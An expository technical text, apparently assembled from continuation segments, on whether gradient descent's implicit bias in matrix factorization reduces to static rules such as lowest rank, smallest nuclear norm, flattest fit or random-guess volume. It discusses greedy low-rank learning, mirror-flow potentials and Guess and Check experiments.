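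However, the rank rule does not fully determine which fit training finds. In the 4×4 problem, the vector $(s, 100s, 1/s, 100/s)$ multiplied by its own transpose is an exact rank-1 fit for every positive $s$, but training finds the fit with $s = 1$. At $s = 2$ the nuclear norm is about 42,504. If the growing component is $uu^{\top}$, gradient flow keeps $u_1^2 + u_2^2 - u_3^2 - u_4^2$ constant. This quantity is zero along the top eigenvector, and among these fits it is zero only at $s = 1$. Minimising rank first and then nuclear norm would also give $s = 1$, so this gap alone does not require a dynamical account.

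The rank rule also gives the wrong answer on some problems. Arora and colleagues' commuting example ends at rank 2 when started from the identity, although setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives an exact fit of rank 1. At depth 2, the disconnected 3×3 problem from the previous section also ends at rank 2, even though rank 1 is possible. Razin and Cohen themselves describe gradient descent more cautiously, as a local search for low rank. *Compressive Sensing* uses the diagonal case to suggest that general matrix recovery should also tend towards low rank, and supports this with recovery tests on 20×20 matrices of rank 2.

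### What the starting determinant decides

Razin and Cohen's theorem for the 2×2 problem covers only positive starting determinants, and the later treatment in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) keeps that condition. With a negative start, the determinant no longer prevents the hidden entry from settling at a finite value, because every exact fit has determinant $-1$. The theorem does not say where such runs end, but we can solve one case exactly. Let balanced layers start with the product

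$$W(0) = \alpha\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values equal $\alpha$ at initialization. The diagonal entries start at zero and stay there, and at depth 2 both off-diagonal entries follow $\dot b = 2b(1-b)$. Training ends with the hidden entry at 0, where the nuclear norm is smallest and the effective rank is highest. Greater depths give the same endpoint. Starts close enough to this one end near the same fit, so not all starts with a negative determinant make the hidden entry diverge.

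A run started at $\alpha$ times the identity has the same observed entries, depth and starting singular values as the previous run. But its singular value along (1, 1) grows while the one along (1, −1) at first shrinks, and the hidden entry increases without limit. A rule that depends only on the exact fits, the depth and the size of the initial weights must give the same answer for both runs, so it will be wrong for at least one. So neither "smallest norm" nor "lowest effective rank" can be right for both runs unless the rule also accounts for the starting directions.

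The sign of the initialization also matters when every entry is observed. Chou and colleagues showed that gradient descent cannot learn the negative eigenvalues of a symmetric target if every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity. If one layer starts slightly different from the rest, gradient descent can learn eigenvalues of either sign.

This is direct evidence that the path matters. In the 2×2 problem, a run that starts with a positive determinant cannot reach any exact fit, because every continuous path to one passes through a matrix with determinant zero, which balanced gradient flow never reaches. The evidence for claim 2 is less direct, because the determinant affects which singular values can grow together rather than the order in which they grow. The result does not establish claim 3, because the determinant's sign is known before training and a static rule could depend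 on the starting point.

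## Can a simpler rule replace the trajectory?

Neither "smallest norm" nor "lowest rank" predicts every result of gradient descent on a matrix factorization, but a more elaborate rule might. To test claim 3, that no property of the final solution alone predicts which solution training reaches, we need to look at the best replacements for the trajectory that researchers have found.

### Building the solution one rank at a time

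Li and colleagues proposed greedy low-rank learning as a substitute for depth-2 gradient flow from a vanishingly small start. They consider symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, written $W = UU^{\top}$. The algorithm begins with $W = 0$ and no columns in $U$, then repeats these steps:

1. Find the largest eigenvalue of $-\nabla\ell(W)$. If it is not positive, stop, because no matrix of the allowed kind has a lower loss.
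2. Otherwise, add the column $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,u$ to $U$, where $u$ is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue and $\epsilon$ is tiny.
3. Run gradient descent on all the columns until the gradient vanishes, then go back to step 1.

Step 2 makes the rank-1 addition of size $\epsilon$ that lowers the loss the most. In the earlier 2×2 problem with 2, 2 and 4 observed, the first column starts in the direction (1, 2.41), and gradient descent turns and stretches it to (1, 2). The product now fits every observed entry, so the algorithm stops with 1 as the hidden entry.

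Gradient descent in step 3 can still change the direction of the older columns. Rank-1 matrix pursuit, an earlier greedy method, chooses new directions in the same way but keeps them fixed and refits only their weights. Li and colleagues compared the two on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of its entries observed. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix fully, while rank-1 matrix pursuit, nuclear norm minimisation and gradient descent from a moderately small start all had difficulty. So "training adds one rank at a time" is an incomplete description, because the greedy algorithm that succeeded skips the long plateaus but still runs the descent between them.

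### Why tiny starts share one path

While $W$ is tiny, training resembles the power iteration described earlier. Let $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ be the two largest eigenvalues of $-\nabla\ell(0)$. If the components of $W$ along the corresponding eigenvectors both start at size $\alpha$, they grow like $\alpha e^{2\mu_1t}$ and $\alpha e^{2\mu_2t}$. When the first reaches 1, the second is about $\alpha^{1-\mu_2/\mu_1}$, which goes to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. By the time $W$ is large enough to change the gradient, it is almost exactly a multiple of $u_1u_1^{\top}$, where $u_1$ is the top eigenvector, and the starting matrix affects only how long this takes.

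Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to the first phase of the greedy algorithm, apart from a shift in time, under two conditions. The largest eigenvalue of $-\nabla\ell(0)$ must be positive and unique, with eigenvector $u_1$, and the initialization must keep some overlap with $u_1u_1^{\top}$ as it shrinks. In this limit, the data alone determine the path, so the greedy algorithm is close to a static rule.

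The theorem does not apply when the largest eigenvalue is tied. In the earlier 2×2 problem with 1s on the diagonal, $-\nabla\ell(0)$ is the identity, so every unit vector is a top eigenvector and the greedy algorithm does not give a unique prediction. At depth 2, two singular values that start in the ratio 1.5 keep that ratio however small they are.

A tie also helps explain why the sign of the determinant mattered in the 2×2 problem from the previous section. For factorizations that may be asymmetric, Li and colleagues stack the two factors to form a larger symmetric problem, so the condition applies to the largest singular value of the gradient. In the 2×2 problem, both singular values of $-\nabla\ell(0)$ equal 1, and the starting directions still matter at any initialization scale.

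### From the first phase to the later ones

In the 4×4 counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture, the first phase ends at a matrix that fits the data exactly, so there are no later phases. If the first phase instead ends at a matrix that does not fit the data, gradient flow stays near it for a while and then leaves. Li and colleagues show that such a matrix is a saddle point with a direction of downward curvature, and that gradient flow from a random start has probability zero of converging to such a saddle.

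To prove that gradient flow then follows the next greedy phase, they need three conditions:

- The matrix at the end of the current phase is a local minimum among matrices of the same or lower rank.
- The largest eigenvalue of $-\nabla\ell$ at that matrix is unique.
- As the start shrinks, gradient flow can approach that matrix in such a way that the new component remains a non-negligible share of the remaining deviation.

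The condition on the new component is hard to verify because, as the current phase settles, its deviation shrinks while the new component grows, and both are tiny. Li and colleagues expect all three conditions to hold in typical problems but leave a proof to future work. The equivalence is therefore proved for the first phase but depends on these conditions in later phases.

Li and colleagues' main experiment also supports the greedy account of the later phases. The target was a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31, and they observed each entry, together with its mirror image, with probability 0.3. The greedy algorithm reached the true matrix in three phases. They then ran depth-2 gradient descent from 20 random starts at each of several scales. Paths from smaller starts stayed closer to the greedy path throughout.

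However, convergence to the greedy path is slow. The largest eigenvalue of the target is about twice the second, but the missing entries nearly remove this gap from the initial gradient, whose top two eigenvalues are 6.23 and 5.41. We can use these two values to estimate the size of the second component when the first reaches 1, assuming that both start at $\alpha$ and the gradient stays constant.

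| Depth | Second component, $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ | Second component, $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0000004 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.00000006 |

At depth 2, making the initialization scale $\alpha$ 1,000 times smaller reduces the second component by a factor of only about 2.5. At depth 3 or more, the second component shrinks roughly in proportion to $\alpha$.

In the deep version of the greedy algorithm, each phase extends the two outer layers along the top eigenvector and adds one small diagonal entry to each middle layer. Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows the algorithm's first phase, but only for product matrices that start at a multiple of the identity. In their experiments, gradient descent passed much closer to the algorithm's stopping points at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 2, and it recovered the target well from initializations of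 about 0.001. The greedy rule describes deep factorizations better than shallow ones at practical initialization scales, although the theory is weaker for deep ones.

### When the greedy rule gives the wrong matrix

The greedy algorithm can miss the lowest rank because gradient descent in each phase can stop before reaching the best fit of that rank. In the disconnected 3×3 problem of Bai and colleagues, the known entries are 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners and 5 in the middle. The first phase ends with the column (1, 0, 3), which fits the corners but leaves 0 in the middle. Changing the column to (1, $\delta$, 3) would raise the middle entry to $\delta^2$ and lower the loss without increasing the rank, so (1, 0, 3) is not a local minimum at rank 1. But the gradient at $\delta = 0$ is zero, so the phase stops there. The next phase adds a column along (0, 1, 0), and the algorithm returns a rank-2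 matrix with 0 in all four hidden positions.

Bai and colleagues found that depth-2 gradient descent from small random weights instead converged to symmetric rank-2 completions that varied with the random seed. The completions still differed between seeds when the initial weights were smaller.

The reason is that the corner errors and the middle error change separate groups of weights. Each group grows along its own direction in the inner dimension, which depends on its random initial weights, and shrinking the weights does not change that direction. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, training from a vanishingly small start ends at

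$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\sqrt5\,c&3\\ \sqrt5\,c&5&3\sqrt5\,c\\ 3&3\sqrt5\,c&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

This has rank 1 only if $c = \pm1$, but the greedy answer has $c = 0$. All these matrices have a nuclear norm of 15, the smallest possible, so minimizing the nuclear norm doesn't distinguish between them either.

The corner component rises before the middle one, as expected from claim 1. But the two groups never interact, so reversing the order would not change the endpoint, and claim 2 fails here. Claim 3 is not supported either, because we can calculate $c$ from the initial weights.

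Connected observations prevent this separation. Bai and colleagues completed random 4×4 matrices of rank 1 to 3, varying the number and positions of the observed entries. Whenever the observations were connected, training reached the lowest rank. They also reconstructed 100 random 10×10 matrices of rank 1 from 19 entries, the number of independent values in such a matrix. Errors were small for both connected patterns they tried and much larger for a disconnected one.

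Their explanation uses sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave. If the rows of the left factor and the columns of the right factor all lie in one $k$-dimensional space, they stay in it, so the rank of the product never exceeds $k$. Disconnected observations create smaller sets of this kind inside the larger ones, and in these smaller sets training can approach a fit that is worse than the best fit of the same rank. Bai and colleagues proved that gradient flow leaves such a point by increasing the rank by one, under conditions that also cover disconnected data. The link between connectivity and lowest rank remains empirical.

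### A distance that determines the endpoint

For diagonal linear networks, a static rule gives the endpoint exactly. The version introduced earlier allows only positive coefficients. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write each coefficient as a difference of squares, $\beta_i = p_i^2 - m_i^2$, and start every $p_i$ and $m_i$ at $\alpha$. All coefficients then start at zero and can take either sign. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

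$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac z2.$$

The proof shows how an entire path can reduce to a formula. Under gradient flow, $\mathrm{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$ changes at a rate proportional to $-\partial L/\partial\beta_i$. In linear regression, this derivative is a sum over the training examples, in which the current error on each example multiplies its $i$-th input. At the end of training, therefore,

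$$\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_i}{2\alpha^2} = \sum_k \nu_k x_{ki},$$

where $x_{ki}$ is the $i$-th input of example $k$ and $\nu_k$ is proportional to the total error accumulated on that example. This is also the condition for minimising $Q_\alpha$ over the exact fits. The history of training enters only through one total per example, and the requirement to fit the data determines those totals.

For $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, the condition becomes $x_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh\nu$ and $x_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh2\nu$, which gives these endpoints:

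| Initial weight $\alpha$ | Exact fit reached |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) |
| 0.001 | (0.0016, 2.499) |

For large $\alpha$, $Q_\alpha$ is nearly proportional to the sum of squares, so training finds the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. For small $\alpha$, it is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values. Unequal initial weights change the rule for large $\alpha$ because they give the squares different coefficients, but their effect disappears as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

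The endpoint can approach its small-$\alpha$ limit very slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. For the constraint $x_1 + 1.1x_2 = 1.1$, the limit is (0, 1). At depth 2, $\alpha$ has to be about $10^{-11}$ before $x_1$ falls to 0.01, while at depth 3 about 0.02 is enough. Woodworth and colleagues show that, in general, depth 2 can require an exponentially small initialization, while a polynomially small one is enough at depth 3. They suggest that this is why earlier experiments on matrix factorization had trouble reaching the limit. As in the greedy theory, a rule that is exact in the limit may still predict an ordinary depth-2 run poorly, but here $Q_\alpha$ also gives the endpoint at every finite $\alpha$.

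Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, show that a formula of this type exists when the parametrization is commuting. A parametrization is commuting if moving the parameters along the gradient of one coefficient for a while, then along the gradient of another, leads to the same place in either order. Diagonal networks satisfy this because each coefficient has its own parameters.

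For a commuting parametrization, Li, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the parameters is equivalent to mirror flow on the coefficients $w$, meaning that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(w) = -\nabla L(w)$$

for a fixed convex function $R$, called the potential. $R$ depends on the parametrization and the initialization but not on the loss. In linear regression, the endpoint is then the exact fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start $w_0$,

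$$R(w) - R(w_0) - \langle\nabla R(w_0), w - w_0\rangle,$$

which measures how far $R$ rises above its tangent at $w_0$. Whenever this theorem applies, claim 3 fails.

### Why general matrix factorization has no such potential

In a symmetric factorization $W = UU^{\top}$, following the gradient of a measurement $\langle A, W\rangle$ multiplies $U$ by the matrix exponential $e^{tA}$, up to the choice of time unit. Two such steps give the same result in either order only if their measurement matrices commute. The same condition made the nuclear norm conjecture provable.

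A 2×2 example shows what happens otherwise. Let $A$ measure the top left entry and $B$ the two off-diagonal entries:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $W$ starts at $\alpha$ times the identity and the negative gradient equals $A$ for one unit of time and then $B$ for one unit, the top left entry of $W$ ends at $18.98\alpha$. If $B$ comes first, it ends at $27.80\alpha$. Under mirror flow, $\nabla R(W)$ would change by the same total in either order, so $W$ would end at the same matrix. Therefore, no fixed potential $R$ can describe this factorization for every loss.

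So the order of the updates matters in a way it doesn't for diagonal networks. This is relevant to claim 2, but in a real run the data and the starting weights determine the errors, so we can't schedule them freely. The example doesn't rule out a rule that depends on the particular loss, so it doesn't establish claim 3.

Asymmetric factorizations face a further obstacle. Different pairs of factors can have the same product, but gradient flow can change that product differently for each pair, as we saw for unbalanced layers. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that no potential exists if gradient flow can reach more than one such pair.

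Woodworth and colleagues extended their formula to very wide two-layer factorizations with commuting measurements by applying $Q$ to the singular values. They saw similar behaviour in matrix completion, where the measurements generally don't commute. From a small enough initialization, training recovered the true low-rank matrix and nearly minimised the nuclear norm. As in the earlier problems with many observations, this result doesn't show whether training is biased toward low norm or low rank.

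### What the endpoint rule leaves out

Even when a potential determines the endpoint, the path may contain steps that can't be inferred from the endpoint. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) describes this path using a 2023 construction by Pesme and Flammarion. It writes $\beta_i = u_iv_i$, sets $u_i^2 - v_i^2 = 2\mu$, and measures time in units of $\tfrac12\ln(1/\mu)$. As $\mu$ goes to zero, the path becomes a series of jumps between saddles.

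Each coefficient has a running total $q_i$ between −1 and 1, which starts at 0 if the coefficient does and changes at the rate $-\partial L/\partial\beta_i$. The coefficient stays at zero while $q_i$ is strictly between −1 and 1. When $q_i$ reaches 1 or −1, the coefficient may take that sign, and all the coefficients jump to the best fit with the permitted signs. For $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, the totals initially grow at rates 5 and 10. At time 0.1, $q_2$ reaches 1 and $x_2$ jumps to 2.5, which solves the equation, so training ends with $x_1$ still at zero.

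A component can also appear and later vanish. The equations $x_1 + 0.6x_3 = 1$, $x_2 + 0.6x_3 = 1$ and $0.5x_3 = 0$ have the single solution (1, 1, 0). But $x_3$ has the steepest initial gradient, so it jumps first, to about 1.24 at time 0.83. At time 1.48, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both jump to 1 and $x_3$ returns to zero, so the endpoint doesn't show that training learned $x_3$ first.

Declèves and colleagues apply the same description to fine-tuning, where training starts from coefficients learned on an earlier task. The endpoint is still the exact fit with the smallest divergence from the start. As $\mu$ goes to zero with the pretrained coefficients fixed, a pretrained coefficient that keeps its sign contributes nothing to the suitably scaled divergence, however large it becomes. A coefficient that started at zero contributes its final absolute value, and a pretrained one that changes sign contributes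 twice its final absolute value. For $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, training from (1, 0) therefore leads to (5, 0), while training from zero leads to (0, 2.5). The static rule gives both endpoints, as long as it includes the starting point.

Declèves and colleagues say that knowing the endpoint is "no longer enough" when the data are noisy, because an exact fit also fits the noise. Training has to find the relevant coefficients before it adds irrelevant ones. They prove that it does for random Gaussian inputs, given enough examples and a strong enough signal, and they derive a rule for when to stop. The path is therefore useful for predicting the model you get by stopping training early. Their result doesn't support claim 3, which is about the exact fit that training would eventually reach.

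### Eigendecompositions instead of gradient descent

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, proposed that repeated eigendecompositions could stand in for the training of nonlinear networks. Their method builds the network one layer at a time. Let $z(x)$ be the vector of features that the previous layer computes from input $x$, and let $y$ be the label, shifted so that its average is zero. For each layer, the method forms

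$$C = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n y_k\,z(x_k)z(x_k)^{\top}$$

and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, together with the direction most correlated with the label. It projects the features onto these directions and passes the result through a random nonlinear layer to produce the next set of features. After the last layer, it fits an ordinary linear or logistic model.

The justification resembles the power-iteration argument. If the layers train one after another, and the initial weights are tiny and much smaller in each later layer, then early in training the main nonlinear part of learning changes a neuron's weights $w$ according to $w(t) \approx e^{c\,Ct}w(0)$. The random coefficient $c$ can have either sign, so large negative eigenvalues of $C$ matter as much as large positive ones. Dandi and colleagues derive this approximation only for short times and present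 wider use of the method as a hypothesis.

The method was tested on separating animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. For both fully connected and convolutional networks, it could match the test error of layer-by-layer gradient descent early in training, and it did better with few examples and few training steps. This suggests that the eigenvectors capture useful features. But networks with similar test errors can compute different functions, and where the method's error was lower, the functions must have differed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which of the many solutions that fit the data gradient descent would reach.

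### Whether a sequence of steps counts as a path

Greedy low-rank learning and repeated eigendecompositions both remove the need to simulate a full training run, but neither works by comparing finished solutions. The second greedy phase starts from the gradient at the end of the first, and each new set of eigenvectors depends on the features from the previous layer. Only the greedy algorithm preserves part of the trajectory that claim 2 is about, because its phases follow the order of training rather than the order of the layers, as the eigendecompositions do.

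One could read the greedy algorithm as a static rule, but applying it would still require computing the intermediate steps. In the limit of small initialization, the algorithm's only input is the data, so we could define $R(W)$ as the distance from $W$ to the algorithm's output, fix it before training, and predict that gradient descent will minimise it. Evaluating this $R$ would require running every greedy phase.

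Even when training proceeds in steps, a simpler rule may still give its endpoint. A diagonal network initialised very close to zero follows a series of jumps, but we can find its endpoint directly by minimising the sum of absolute values. No similar rule is known for the greedy description of general matrix completion, so Claim 3 is still open there. The missing potential rules out one important family of static rules, but a function tailored to the observed entries could still give the same answer as the greedy steps.

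## Would a solution chosen without gradient descent also have low rank?

The previous section's substitutes for the trajectory all imitated gradient descent to some extent. A harder test is to choose a solution without gradient descent and see whether it still has low rank. It would if the only matrix that fitted the data had low rank, if the low-rank fits were also the flattest, or if most weight settings that fitted the data had a low-rank product.

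### When only one matrix fits

The factorization $W = UU^{\top}$ can represent only positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. This restriction can leave only one matrix that fits the data. Suppose a symmetric 2×2 matrix has 1 and 0 on its diagonal and a hidden off-diagonal entry $x$. Its determinant is $-x^2$, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so $x = 0$. The resulting matrix has rank 1, and any method that fits the data with this factorization will find it.

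Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018), in *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing*, argue that the same can happen in larger problems. Let $y_k = \langle A_k, W\rangle$ be the measurements, and suppose that some weighted sum $B = \sum_k \varphi_kA_k$ has only positive eigenvalues. Write $B = VV^{\top}$ and change coordinates to $Y = V^{\top}WV$. Every fit then satisfies

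$$\mathrm{tr}(Y) = \mathrm{tr}(WB) = \sum_k \varphi_ky_k,$$

which depends only on the data. The trace of a positive semidefinite matrix equals its nuclear norm, so all the fits have the same nuclear norm in the new coordinates. If only one matrix that matches the measurements has the smallest nuclear norm, no other positive semidefinite fit can exist.

Positive semidefinite fits can differ even when they all have the same nuclear norm. In the earlier problem with 1 in both diagonal entries, every such fit has nuclear norm 2, but the hidden off-diagonal entry can be anything from −1 to 1. To rule this out, Geyer and colleagues require a version of the restricted isometry property for the transformed measurements. They argue that it holds for random measurement matrices of the form $Z^{\top}Z$ with Gaussian $Z$. One step of the argument treats $V$ as fixed although it depends on the same random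 matrices, so part of the support for their claim comes from the experiments.

In one experiment, the target was a 15×15 matrix of rank 1. Ordinary least squares needed 120 measurements, one for each independent entry of a symmetric matrix. Least squares restricted to positive semidefinite matrices found a fairly good solution with far fewer. Other tests reconstructed rank-1 quantum states, using 9% to 50% as many measurements as unknowns. Minimising the nuclear norm, minimising the Euclidean norm and simply looking for a positive semidefinite fit all came within 0.005 of a target with norm 1. Gradient descent on a square $U$ was less accurate, with errors of up to 0.03.

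When only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the observations, its low rank is no evidence for claim 2, that the order of growth decides which fit training reaches. But if a diagonal entry is hidden, there is always more than one fit, because we can increase that entry without changing any observed entry or creating a negative eigenvalue. In the usual 2×2 example, where both off-diagonal entries are 2 and the observed diagonal entry is 4, every hidden entry of 1 or more gives a positive semidefinite fit.

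A general product $W_2W_1$ has no such restriction on its eigenvalues, so many matrices always fit the measurements exactly when there are fewer measurements than entries. *Implicit Regularization Makes Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing Robust to Perturbations* (2023) proves that gradient descent from a small random start can still reconstruct a low-rank matrix in this setting, a result that cannot be explained by there being only one exact fit.

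### What the flattest fit looks like

Flatness describes how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from an exact fit. One measure is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which sums the curvature along each weight. With one weight per layer and the loss $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, the trace at an exact fit is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. It equals 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1), although the product is 1 in both cases.

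We can compare product matrices by the lowest trace among all the weight settings that produce each one. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) worked out this value for depth 2 in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*. If every entry is observed, the lowest trace is proportional to the product matrix's nuclear norm. In matrix completion, it is proportional to the nuclear norm of a rescaled matrix, in which each entry is multiplied by $\sqrt{r_ic_j}$, where $r_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers of observed entries in its row and column.

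This rule can disagree with both of the static rules considered earlier. Take the 2×2 problem with 2, 2 and 1 observed and the top left entry $x$ hidden. The rescaled matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&2\sqrt2\\2\sqrt2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 2$.

| Rule | Hidden entry | Singular values of the completed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank | 4 | 5 and 0 |
| Smallest nuclear norm | 1 | 3 and 1 |
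| Flattest fit at depth 2 | 2 | 3.56 and 0.56 |

Depth-2 gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization gives 4, because the first phase of greedy low-rank learning reaches the rank-1 fit. The flattest fit can therefore have a higher rank than the one gradient flow finds.

The flatness account does better when there are many measurements. Ding and colleagues prove that every flattest fit equals the true matrix once the number of random Gaussian measurements exceeds a constant multiple of the rank times the larger dimension. The rescaling then has little effect, so the flattest fit behaves like the one with the smallest nuclear norm. For matrix completion, they prove only approximate recovery, and they need more observed entries than nuclear norm minimisation needs for exact recovery. In their experiments with rank-2 matrices, the flattest fits recovered the target exactly almost as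 often as nuclear norm minimisation did. But they found these fits by solving a convex optimisation problem, so the experiments don't show which solution gradient descent finds.

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the theory to every depth of at least 2. If the measurements preserve the Euclidean norm of every rank-1 matrix well enough, the lowest Hessian trace for a product matrix $W$ is approximately proportional to

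$$\|W\|_*^{\,2-2/N},$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. This expression increases with the nuclear norm at every depth, so the flattest fit always has nearly the smallest nuclear norm. With an isometry constant of 0.1, it is at most 22% above the minimum. The proof writes the trace approximately as a sum of $N$ terms, one for each layer, and bounds their average from below by their geometric mean. The partial products in that mean then combine into powers of the nuclear norm.

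Outside this setting, greater depth can make the flattest fit less low-rank. Gatmiry and colleagues also solved the case of a single measurement. If that measurement is the trace of $W$ and $W$ is symmetric, the flattest fit minimises $\sum_r\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$. For a 2×2 matrix with trace 2, all positive semidefinite fits are equally flat at depth 2, while at depth 3 the identity is the flattest. Gradient flow at depth 3, from the slightly unequal start used earlier, instead drives the singular values apart, to 1.90 and 0.10.

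Ding and colleagues found a similar effect in diagonal models of sparse vectors with 1,000 entries. The flattest fit recovered the vector at depth 2, but its error grew considerably at greater depths.

### Does training look for flat fits?

Gatmiry and colleagues compared two training methods experimentally, though they do not analyse the training path. They reconstructed 60×60 matrices of rank 3 from 600 Gaussian measurements, at depths 2, 3, 5 and 10. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few randomly chosen examples at each step, ended with a large test error. When they added fresh random noise to the measured values at every step, the Hessian trace and the nuclear norm fell together, and training approached the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Earlier theory had predicted this drift when steps are small and training has already fitted the data.

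That result depends on the noise. Plain gradient descent has no such drift, because its gradient is zero at every exact fit. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model in which SGD reaches the flattest minimum only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. Uneven noise leads to sharper solutions.

Large steps can still rule out some sharp fits. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is unstable near a minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds $2/\eta$. In the example with one weight per layer, any step size above about 0.01 rules out (10, 0.1), while (1, 1) remains stable up to 0.5. This condition rules out no fits under gradient flow, which is the limit as the step size goes to zero.

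Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived an exact formula for the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at every exact fit of a fully observed target. Their formula also shows that which fit is flattest depends on how flatness is measured. At depth 2, the largest eigenvalue is smallest exactly when each layer's largest singular value is the square root of the target's largest singular value. Minimising the Hessian's trace for a square target requires fully balanced layers. All exact fits in their setting have the same product matrix, so choosing the flattest fit by either measure does not change what the model has learned.

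Choosing the flattest solution is therefore a static rule with proved recovery guarantees, but the proofs do not show that ordinary gradient descent from a small initialization follows this rule, and the 2×2 example shows that it sometimes does not.

### Guess and Check

The volume hypothesis more directly challenges the importance of training. Under this hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up much more of the weight space than those that generalize badly. Any method that fits the data should then find a solution that generalizes well, unless it is designed to find a bad one.

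Guess and Check tests the hypothesis by drawing all the weights at random from a chosen distribution, the prior, until a draw fits the training data. This is equivalent to drawing once from the prior restricted to weights that fit. The "volume" of a group of solutions is its probability under that restricted distribution, so it depends on the prior.

Early experiments disagreed on whether Guess and Check generalizes about as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it does, and that wider networks improve it. In 2024, Peleg and Hein attributed these results to the initialization and the way the loss was normalized. In their own experiments, Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, and width helped only gradient descent. They used two-class problems with at most 32 training examples because random guessing quickly takes too much computation.

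Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger training sets with a method from statistical physics. For image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1, they estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It becomes less likely to return to accuracy combinations it has already visited, so it also reaches very rare ones. The most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors is what randomly sampling those networks would usually give.

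The table gives the results for the smallest of the three architectures, which has about 76,000 parameters. The last column is the test error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling, accuracy | Gradient descent, accuracy | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
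| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Gradient descent did better in every comparison, but its lead in percentage points generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this trend reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used more data and often found that typical fits matched or beat SGD.

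The evidence for a shrinking advantage is weaker than it looks, because accuracies near 100% leave less room for a gap. From 30 to 600 examples, the error ratio rose for all three architectures on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks.

### Why width defeats random guessing

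For matrix factorization, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that as the hidden layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. The theorem covers linear factorizations and some nonlinear ones, such as those with the tanh activation. It assumes a fixed depth and a fixed threshold for what counts as fitting the data. With Gaussian weights, Guess and Check's advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the width.

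At depth 2, each entry of a linear product matrix is a sum of $k$ random terms, one for each hidden unit. As $k$ grows, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables, and in that limit knowing some entries gives no information about the others. In the 2×2 example, a very wide factorization that happened to match the observed entries 2, 2 and 4 would have an unrelated random number as its fourth entry.

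Gradient descent doesn't have this problem. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that it recovers low-rank matrices at depth 2 from a very small Gaussian initialization, if the measurements have the restricted isometry property. Its probability of failure falls exponentially with width. Alexander and colleagues combined the two theorems to get what they believe are the first proved cases where Guess and Check generalizes worse than gradient descent.

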